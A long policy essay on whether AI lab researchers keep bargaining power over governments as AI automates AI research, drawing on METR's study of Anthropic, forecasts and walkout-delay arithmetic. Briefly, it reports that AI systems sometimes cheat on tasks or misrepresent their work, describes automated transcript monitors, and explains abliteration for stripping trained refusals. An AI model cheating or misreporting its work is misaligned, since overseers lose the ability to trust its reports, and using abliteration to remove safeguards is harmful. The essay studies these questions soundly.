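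Beating the researcher 64% of the time doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. The improvement between the two dates is more informative. But choosing the next step in an afternoon's work is very different from deciding which project should get a month of computing, and Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing goals. It considers research taste a human advantage "for now".

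Anthropic argues that this advantage may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. This is a fair description of much of the work, but it doesn't show that a lab could do without the few people who decide what to scale up.

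There is even less evidence on how well AI systems judge results. Claude graded several of the tests above, so the same blind spot could affect both the work and the grade. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. A lab that removed its researchers would need another way to catch this.

People at Anthropic already look at very little of what the agents do. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. These monitors screen for dangerous behavior, but the company still seems to rely on its researchers to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

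### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, comes closest to measuring automation directly. The company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

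By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

The last of these figures is the most important for a government thinking of replacing the staff. Some of that supervision may have been light enough for a newcomer to manage. But if the remaining work includes the few decisions that everything else depends on, the lab couldn't continue without its existing staff even if 90% of the work were automated.

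### Running the organization

None of these tests covers running a lab, which includes dividing computing power among competing teams, deciding when a model is ready, settling arguments and noticing when a project is failing. AI surely helps with the paperwork, but nobody has published a test in which it made these decisions for a frontier lab over several months, and such a test would be hard to score.

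In October 2025, Sam Altman announced OpenAI's internal goals of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki described the researcher as a system that could complete larger research projects on its own. Altman admitted that OpenAI might fail completely.

The first date has passed, and whether OpenAI met that goal depends on what one expects of an intern. GPT-6 could carry out substantial research tasks that a person had assigned, which is roughly what interns do, but its debugging failures show that it still needed help from experienced researchers. The deadline for the second goal, which matters more here, was 15 months away in December 2026. Even if a system could complete whole projects, people might still choose which projects it worked on.

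### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5 METR published a study of Anthropic, the most thorough outside study so far of how much AI was speeding up a lab. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. Anthropic had invited the study while preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

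METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

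Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other labs do.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and that much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

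Outsiders cannot check much of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

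*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have helped show which human work was still holding the lab back. Mowshowitz also notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. Only the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

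The redactions suggest that Anthropic knows things competitors would find useful, but they don't show how much that knowledge depends on particular people. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic is probably about right, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic could manage with fewer researchers, because a lab can speed up enormously and still need all of them.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

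A doubling of progress implies that AI has made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Models improve through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one unit, progress in methods has to triple to three units for overall progress to double to four.

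Second, finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays the same, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labor. Cotra uses a speedup in methods of two to three times, which implies four to nine times as much effective labor, then raises the labor estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

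The answer depends heavily on how much researchers must be sped up to double the rate of progress. Redwood Research guessed that about fivefold would be enough. Anthropic had suggested that it would take roughly ten times the speedup it had observed, which Redwood found very hard to believe. Cotra's figure of ten is encouragingly close to the staff's 12, but both are rough and may agree by luck.

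Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The researcher is still working on all ten days, so the speedup also doesn't mean that Anthropic could dismiss nine researchers out of ten.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

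In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In a private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The public wording was accurate, but "about twice as fast" would have told readers more.

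METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it amended its filing to say it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It said it had not based this decision on what it had observed from current models.

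After reading METR's findings, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement matters for safety rules, but less for whether the lab still needs its staff, because the threshold concerns speed and a company could meet it without fully automating any job.

### Forecasts of a lab without researchers

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a milestone that is closer to the question, the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the earliest of their forecasts gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

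They estimate the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times, which amounts to crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed in METR's figure of 1.9. Their simplest method extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line and predicts that the milestone will be reached in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for AI-led work gives late 2027, and extending the speedups staff report gives mid-2028. When they adjusted their full model to match METR's finding, its median date was February 2027.

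These methods share much of the same evidence, nearly all of it from one company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The full model had also given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November 2026, so updating its starting point may not be enough to fix it. Still, progress was faster than the model predicted, and anyone who was confident that researchers would be indispensable in 2030 should be less confident now.

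The milestone also covers only researchers, and a lab needs other staff. A company that would choose AI over people if it could have only one might still do better with both.

### The intelligence explosion paper and its bottlenecks

In September, Chan and colleagues examined whether automated research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. The group includes Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It expects AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

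The proposed mechanism is a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single lab's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas labs employ thousands. Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could slow the loop: diminishing returns as people use up the easy ideas, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time.

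Economists summarize diminishing returns to research with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvement adds researchers faster than the problems get harder, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

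Automated researchers still have to test their ideas on chips, which could well limit how fast they make progress. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion in AI progress. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale, software improvements might be enough. Nobody knows which is true. Training runs can take three months or more, which could also set a minimum time between generations of models, though labs can keep improving a model after its main training.

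Not all of these bottlenecks would keep the staff important. A shortage of chips slows a lab whether people or AI do the research, and it makes researchers more valuable only if they choose experiments better than AI does. Tasks that are hard to automate protect staff more directly, but Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks those are. They also conclude that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably getting close.

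### What researchers themselves expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left such labs, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

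Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress gradually from coding assistant to independent researcher. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than lab researchers. Lab researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but they also work among people who believe in rapid progress, and many own shares that would gain from it.

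One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Several participants expected the government to intervene if a lab kept a powerful research system to itself, and one lab scientist imagined an FBI raid. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. But in the detailed results, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep the systems internal.

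Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven did not take part. They recruited ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and chose others for their writing on self-improving AI. People who take that possibility seriously were probably more likely to accept. The interviews also took place before most of the automation described above, so they are better evidence of what researchers feared than of what AI can do.

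### The condemnation of Anthropic

On November 18 the Future of Life Institute publicized a statement that called on society to curb Anthropic's political influence and "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the author Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, Nobel laureates and the institute's own leaders. They mainly objected to Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement.

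Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, saying its executives warn that the technology could cause human extinction but present it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute also accused the company of dropping promises to pause unsafe development and of weakening proposed laws. It wants Anthropic to stop its work on self-improvement immediately and push for a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

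Anthropic argues that stopping alone would only change which company leads, so it favors the kind of coordinated slowdown that the July statement asked the government to prepare for. The company believes "it would be good for the world to have the option" of a pause, The Decoder reports. Anthropic expects it would join a pause if the other leading developers verifiably did too.

The answer is partly persuasive, because OpenAI's models are close behind and OpenAI has set target dates for its own goals. But it would justify almost anything short of being the most reckless lab, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic needs to be at the front of the race to automate AI research. Anthropic could slow its work on self-improvement somewhat and still have models good enough to matter. Its critics have not shown that competitors would slow down too, or that the world would be safer if less cautious labs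 automated research first.

### What a government could have done without the staff

If the US government had seized a leading American lab in early December 2026, with its chips, code, data and models, and every researcher had walked out, it would not have had the automated researchers Curran describes, who would carry on the work regardless, because they did not yet exist. It could still have made some use of what it had seized.

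It could have kept the existing models running, with help from the cloud companies and ordinary engineers. Coding agents could have maintained and adapted much of the software, made training code faster, repeated earlier experiments and tested variations on a known method. All of these tasks have clear goals and results that a machine can check.

The government could probably also have retrained an existing model to refuse less, given a few competent outside specialists. Refusal rates are easy to measure, and the specialists could have learned how the training worked from the lab's records. The retrained model might have been less reliable in ways newcomers would miss, and the models might have refused to help. But a staff walkout by itself would have been a weak defense against this demand.

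The government very likely could not have produced a successor that stayed at the frontier. Someone would have had to choose a research program, commit months of scarce computing to it and recognize when a promising result was false. Agents could have made suggestions about all three, but in the best public evidence they led only about a quarter of the research, and the lab's own staff supervised everything they did.

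It also could not have replaced the people who make a lab work as an organization. Any managers it hired would have needed months to learn which teams to trust and which problems were urgent, and frontier AI would have advanced in the meantime.

How many staff the government would have needed to keep is much less clear. A few dozen experienced researchers, with agents doing the rest, might have been enough to continue the research at a slower pace, and no published test rules that out. Anthropic's unpublished evidence might also show that its systems could do more alone than the public figures suggest. The judgment could become outdated quickly, since the share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

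## What would end staff influence, and how each cause would show

A realistic walkout would involve only some of a lab's researchers. How much it would slow the lab would depend on how much of the lab's progress needs people, how many leave, and how long it takes to replace them. Automation reduces the need for people, but other changes could end staff influence sooner, and some would be easier to see from outside.

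### What a walkout would cost

A simple formula shows how these quantities combine. The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Delay = share of progress that depends on staff × share of staff who leave × months to replace them

Suppose 80% of a lab's progress depends on staff, half of them leave, and replacing them takes 18 months. The lab works at 60% of its normal speed for those 18 months and ends up 0.8 × 0.5 × 18 = 7.2 months behind. If automation has cut the share of progress that depends on staff to 30%, the same walkout puts the lab behind by 2.7 months.

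Whether a government would care about such a delay depends on how far ahead it is. On May 1, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that American models led Chinese ones by about eight months. A delay of 7.2 months at every American lab would use up nearly all of that lead, while a delay of 2.7 months would leave more than five months. A president might change a policy to avoid the longer delay but accept the shorter one. A walkout at a single lab would matter much less, because other American labs are usually only weeks behind.

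The American lead is hard to measure. CAISI estimates each model's ability from its answers to test questions, taking their difficulty into account, and then finds when an American model first reached the ability of the latest Chinese one. By this method DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but on the tests its developer chose to report, it looked only two months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model roughly matched an American one released six months earlier. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

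The formula is also crude. It assumes that all the replacements arrive on the last day. If they arrived steadily over the 18 months, the delay would be about half as long. But the delay could also be longer than the formula gives, because the people most willing to leave might be the hardest to replace, and those who stayed might lose motivation.

### Why leverage can rise before it falls

A month's delay costs more when AI is improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace a delay of 7.2 months costs 8.4 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Now suppose that automation doubles the pace while making the lab less dependent on its staff. With half the staff leaving and 18 months to replace them, as before, the result is:

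| Share of progress that depends on staff | Points gained per year | Delay in months | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 28 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 28 | 2.7 | 6.3 |

Staff have the most leverage in the middle row, although the lab needs them less than it used to. Their leverage grows as long as progress speeds up faster than the lab's dependence on them falls. If the outside estimate is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and the lab still depends on people for most of its important decisions, its staff may have had more leverage in December than a year earlier.

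The share of progress that depends on staff can also differ greatly from the share of work they do. If every large experiment needed approval from one of 20 people who could tell a promising result from a false one, the lab would stall without them even if machines did 98% of the work. Those 20 people would have a great deal of leverage, and a group that small could easily agree on a demand.

But 20 people are also much easier to buy off or frighten than 2,000, so a small group has a strong position only if its members would hold out against both. Paying each of 20 people $50 million would cost $1 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in an average month of early 2026. Paying 2,000 people the same amount would cost $100 billion. A government that preferred threats could investigate 20 people's taxes, visas and old emails without a new law.

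### Automated research

Automation reduces staff leverage once a lab can lose people without falling behind. The clearest sign would be a case of this happening, such as a lab losing most of a senior training team and still releasing a leading model on schedule. Several such cases would be much stronger evidence than one, which could be luck.

Pay is another sign that outsiders can follow. A lab that no longer needs experienced researchers should stop outbidding its rivals for them. In August labs were still recruiting one another's most senior people on extravagant terms, which suggests that they expected to need them for some time, though a lab might also hire a senior researcher to learn a competitor's secrets.

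Automation could also make people faster to replace, long before it can do their work. An agent that has read every experiment log, code review and internal message could explain to a newcomer why the lab abandoned an approach two years ago. In the worked example, cutting the replacement time from 18 months to 6 would shorten the delay from 7.2 months to 2.4, even if 80% of progress still depended on people. This change would show in how soon new researchers can run important projects alone. Labs could measure this easily, but they have little reason to publish it.

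By December, AI led about a quarter of the research at Anthropic, always under supervision, so automation had weakened the staff's influence there but not ended it. If this changes, outsiders may find out late, because labs keep much of the best evidence secret.

### Control moving to executives

Staff have little formal control over which government contracts a lab signs, because executives already decide that, but they can slow or expose what executives decide. They lose that ability when fewer people know what the lab is doing, and when a few managers can assign work directly to AI systems.

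Some signs would be visible only from inside the lab. Staff might notice that fewer people can start a large training run or change a model's instructions, or that they now learn about their employer's contracts from the news. The restrictions on internal chat groups that DeepMind organizers complained about are a mild example. It would be much more serious if an executive had unrestricted use of an unreleased model and nobody else could read the activity logs.

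A government might misjudge how far this had gone. As jhallard points out, officials can easily see a lab's benchmark scores, compliance records and eagerness to sign agreements, but struggle to see how fast it learns from its experiments or who will be ahead in six months. They could therefore assume that securing the chief executive had secured the lab, and discover their mistake only when its next model was worse than they expected.

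At the end of 2026, executives held most of the formal power, as the Pentagon deals showed, but they still relied on large research teams to carry out their plans.

### Security clearances and compartments

Classified work can reduce staff influence without replacing anyone. A compartment restricts who may know about a project, even among people with a security clearance. Researchers can't object to a project they haven't heard of, and those working on it can't consult colleagues outside the compartment. Anyone who discloses the project risks prosecution, and losing a clearance usually means losing the job that required it.

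A government could also use clearances to favor particular labs. jhallard suggests that it could require clearances for certain kinds of AI work, then exempt cooperative companies. Researchers who could not get a clearance would have to move to an approved lab or give up that work.

The United States has taken early steps in this direction. According to The Cairo Review, a June executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which labs give the government access to certain new models for 30 days before release, with classified testing. *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, adds that the order has the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. *Locked Down* expects secrecy to reinforce itself, because once the important facts are classified, the intelligence agencies can say that only they know enough to decide.

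These measures cover testing and using finished models. Core research still appeared to be unclassified at the end of 2026, and staff at different labs could discuss at least some of their concerns openly. The sign of real change would be labs requiring clearances for ordinary research jobs, such as designing training methods, and moving foreign researchers off the main models.

That change would delay the lab's work, which gives staff some protection. Clearances often take months, and many researchers are not citizens. If 40% of a lab's staff could not get one, the effect would resemble a walkout by 40%. With the other numbers from the worked example, the government would delay its own lab by about 5.8 months. It would probably start with small projects instead, and staff might not see a clear moment to object.

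### A stock-market listing

Anthropic's planned listing may eventually cost its staff influence, as investors press for growth, but it could strengthen them first.

Employees of a private company are often rich only on paper. After the company lists on a stock exchange, they can sell their vested shares, usually after a waiting period of about six months, and can then afford to quit. A mass resignation from a listed lab would also move the share price within minutes and prompt questions from pension fund managers. A government that depends on a rising stock market would then have another reason to avoid a fight with the lab's staff.

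Listed companies also have stricter duties to tell investors the truth. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It might protect a researcher who reported suspicions that a lab had misled investors about the safety of its models, but it would not cover a general complaint about military work.

The signs of lasting damage to staff influence would come later. Directors might accept a profitable contract because shareholders could object to turning it down, or new employees might care mainly about the share price. The government could also become a shareholder, and a large stake would let officials press their case from inside the company. The Cairo Review notes that in June President Trump showed interest in government stakes in the leading labs, and that the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In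 December these effects were still mostly predictions.

### Rivals and open-weight models close behind

A refusal does little to hinder a government that can get a model nearly as good elsewhere. The government could use another company's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Staff can't withdraw a model that the government has already downloaded, and the government can remove its safeguards.

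From January to late 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this Chinese open-weight model scored 55 on one independent index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. The Pentagon would surely hesitate to rely on a Chinese model, but Raschka put Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind. If every closed lab in America had refused a particular use in December, the government could still have downloaded an American model as capable as the best closed models of about June.

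Six months would matter for some uses. In July, the British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined the earlier Kimi K3 and found it significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. An agency looking for flaws in an adversary's network wants the best system available, but last year's may be good enough for sorting through purchased location records. Staff therefore have less power over surveillance than over cyber operations.

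The best sign is the gap between American and Chinese models on the specific task a government cares about, not the gap on a general index. If the American lead is narrow, a staff refusal over finished models could harm the government less, because it has a Chinese substitute, though one it may not want to use. A refusal to build new models could harm it more, because any delay at American labs is more alarming when a Chinese rival is close.

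### Whether restraint by US staff helps China

The most common objection to staff using their leverage is that Chinese labs won't stop. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a lab's version of this concern, arguing that if China's government led in AI, it could automate repression at home without needing human enforcers, and sell the tools abroad. A very close race would also push labs in both countries to release models with less testing.

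Some evidence supports the worry about safety. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. But in July CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, although it never refused when asked to build attacks as part of a longer technical task.

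Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, including tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that copy American models, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. In the worked example, a delay of 7.2 months would leave the United States less than a month ahead, and someone who fears Chinese leadership in AI could reasonably think no contract dispute is worth that delay.

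#### Could Chinese lab staff refuse?

Chinese researchers have much less legal room to refuse. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982 and permits only unions that belong to the official federation. A 2017 law requires citizens and organizations to assist state intelligence work. Collective complaints are still possible, since many Chinese programmers protested online against 72-hour weeks in 2019. But there seems to be no public case of staff at a leading Chinese AI lab refusing military or surveillance work. The lack of public cases is weak evidence about what staff think, because a refusal might never become public.

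Chinese lab staff may have some influence through slowing their work or changing jobs, but they are much less able to make a public demand and bargain over it. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but can't compel good research, and that a nationalized lab could fall behind if its best people left. Chinese policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between employers and more computing power, which suggests that officials know they have to attract talent.

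#### Replies to the objection

Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They separate China's own computing power, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including through chip smuggling, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If American models improved more slowly, Chinese labs would have less to copy.

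An American slowdown could shrink the lead much less if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American labs. In the worked example, American labs start eight months ahead and make 10.8 months of progress in 18 months. If Chinese labs make a full 18 months of progress on their own, the lead shrinks to 0.8 months. If half of Chinese progress depends on copying American labs, and that half slows by the same proportion as American progress, Chinese labs make 14.4 months of progress and the lead shrinks to 4.4 months.

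Nobody knows whether one half is the right figure. *America First*, an essay that supports pacing, argues that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, and predicts that a slowdown in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere. But it also credits Chinese labs with techniques that American labs have adopted. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports analysts' view that copying only partly explains the narrowing gap, and cites efficiency as another factor.

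A shortage of chips also limits how fast China could take advantage of an American delay. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese labs Minimax and Zhipu combined. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. These limits make a short American delay less dangerous, but a long one would still be unsafe.

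Many refusals wouldn't slow American AI. A lab that declines to help profile Americans can keep improving its models at full speed, and China gains nothing. The objection that refusals help China applies only if the government responds by disrupting the lab, or if staff stop other work in support of the refusal. Even then, the government shares responsibility for the delay, because it could drop the demand.

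If it is dangerous for China's government to stop needing human enforcers who might refuse orders, it is dangerous for any government, though much less so where courts and elections work. The China objection therefore seems to be a strong argument against a long general strike at American labs, but a weak one against staff refusing a specific domestic use while continuing their other work.

### What could outlast the staff's leverage

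Staff could use their leverage to win protections that outlast it. Each protection below would make some abuses harder, but a determined government could get around it.

#### Laws

A law can still bind a government that no longer needs the people who asked for the law. Congress could ban specific uses of AI, let people harmed by those uses sue, or give outside evaluators the right to inspect the most capable models. *Locked Down* urges Congress to pass at least a modest law soon, because laws written in a crisis tend to give the executive more power. It cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It also argues that outside evaluators who are better than the government's own would weaken the case for moving oversight into the intelligence agencies.

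Congress can repeal a law, or a president can secretly break it. In 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The public learned of the program from a newspaper four years later. A ban on AI surveillance would need someone outside the executive branch who could find out whether agencies were obeying it.

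*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a harder case, in which the US government runs the main effort to build AI that matches people at every mental task. It proposes a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before it could train new models or give them more access. Congress would give the board binding legal authority. Technical staff could start an emergency pause themselves. A president could try to fill the board with loyalists, so its members would need fixed terms and some protection against dismissal.

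#### Treaties

If the United States and China signed a treaty to limit automated research, each would watch for cheating and have a reason to object to it. A government that broke the treaty would expect the other to speed up its own research. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends starting early on ways to check compliance, including controls built into chips.

Governments can also leave treaties. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and AI developers could release a new generation of models in that time. Treaties are also poorly suited to some of the practices staff object to, such as domestic surveillance. China has no obvious reason to care if an American agency profiles Americans, and is very unlikely to accept foreign inspection of its own surveillance.

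#### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblowing could remain useful after most staff had gone. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff to get safety disputes resolved, with a representative speaking for them so they could stay anonymous. Legal protection would cover anyone who reasonably believed their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a fast route for urgent warnings, modeled on an intelligence system that cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

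A government could respond by classifying the project and revoking the whistleblower's clearance. Courts give presidents wide discretion over clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Whistleblower protection is therefore much more useful if it includes a right to take classified concerns to members of Congress or an independent inspector, though it would have no effect in a lab that no longer had human staff.

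#### A required minimum of human staff

A law could require a lab to keep enough people to understand and stop its work. Nuclear forces similarly require two people to be present for certain tasks. Unlike most protections, a staffing law would directly preserve somebody's ability to refuse.

The number of people matters less than what they can do. If 20 reviewers had to review 6,000 decisions a day, working eight hours without a break, they would have 96 seconds for each and would probably approve nearly everything. A useful rule would limit how many decisions each person handles, let reviewers stop a project without their manager's consent, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. The government could still exempt itself in an emergency or appoint reviewers who approve everything. Companies would complain, with some justification, that the rule made them slower than foreign competitors.

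#### Refusals trained into models

A model's trained refusals remain after the staff leave, but they do little to constrain a government that has the weights, because removing them takes little compute. In a method called abliteration, people compare a model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, find the pattern associated with refusing, and suppress it. CAISI notes that open-weight models are vulnerable to this and similar methods, and a government with a lab's weights could use them too.

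Developers could instead try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. *Locked Down* suggests research on removing such skills so that others can't easily train them back in. This might work for specialized knowledge about pathogens. It's less promising for surveillance, which mostly requires reading, sorting and matching records, because a model needs those same skills for ordinary office work.

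### The case that no window exists

All of this assumes that staff have leverage to lose, but a skeptic can reply that they never had any, because governments already control what a lab needs to operate. *Locked Down* points out that frontier AI depends on large data centers and nervous investors, both of which a government can reach. It compares AI to tanks and missiles, earlier powerful technologies that states brought under their control. It also predicts that this control will strengthen itself, since a government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips and detect competitors.

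The government could use chips, power, visas and law against labs and their staff. Officials could delay chip deliveries or electricity connections for a defiant lab, and jhallard thinks a cooperative lab could take over an existing data center within weeks. They could also refuse to renew foreign researchers' visas, and the June directive cut some of those researchers off from their own models in an afternoon. A researcher who quits over any of this can't continue the same work at home, because frontier research needs thousands of chips. A walkout meant to prevent government control could also bring it about sooner. The Cairo Review says that if employees revolt against defense work, policymakers may seek stronger legal powers instead of waiting for the market to solve the problem.

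The record in 2026 partly supports the skeptic. No government publicly changed a policy to keep a lab's researchers at work. When officials restored access to Anthropic's models in June, they were dealing with the company's leaders and had their own reasons for wanting the models back.

But most of the powers on the skeptic's list, such as closing a data center, deporting a researcher or banning a model, can stop work but can't produce a better model. jhallard similarly argues that regulation can hold back an uncooperative lab but does little to improve a cooperative one. *Locked Down* acknowledges that the government also depends on the labs, because it would lose its strategic edge and a stock-market boom if they failed. So the government can use its powers freely only if it is willing to accept slower progress.

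The skeptic therefore seems right about existing models. A government that wants to put a finished model to a new use, or take it off the market, has never needed much from the people who built it. The skeptic's claim is much less convincing for models not yet built, at least until machines can build them. Staff have not tested their influence over future models, because none of the refusals of 2026 stopped a lab's research. For a serious test, researchers at several labs would have to stop work on future models over a demand the government could meet, and the administration would have to want those models badly enough to negotiate.
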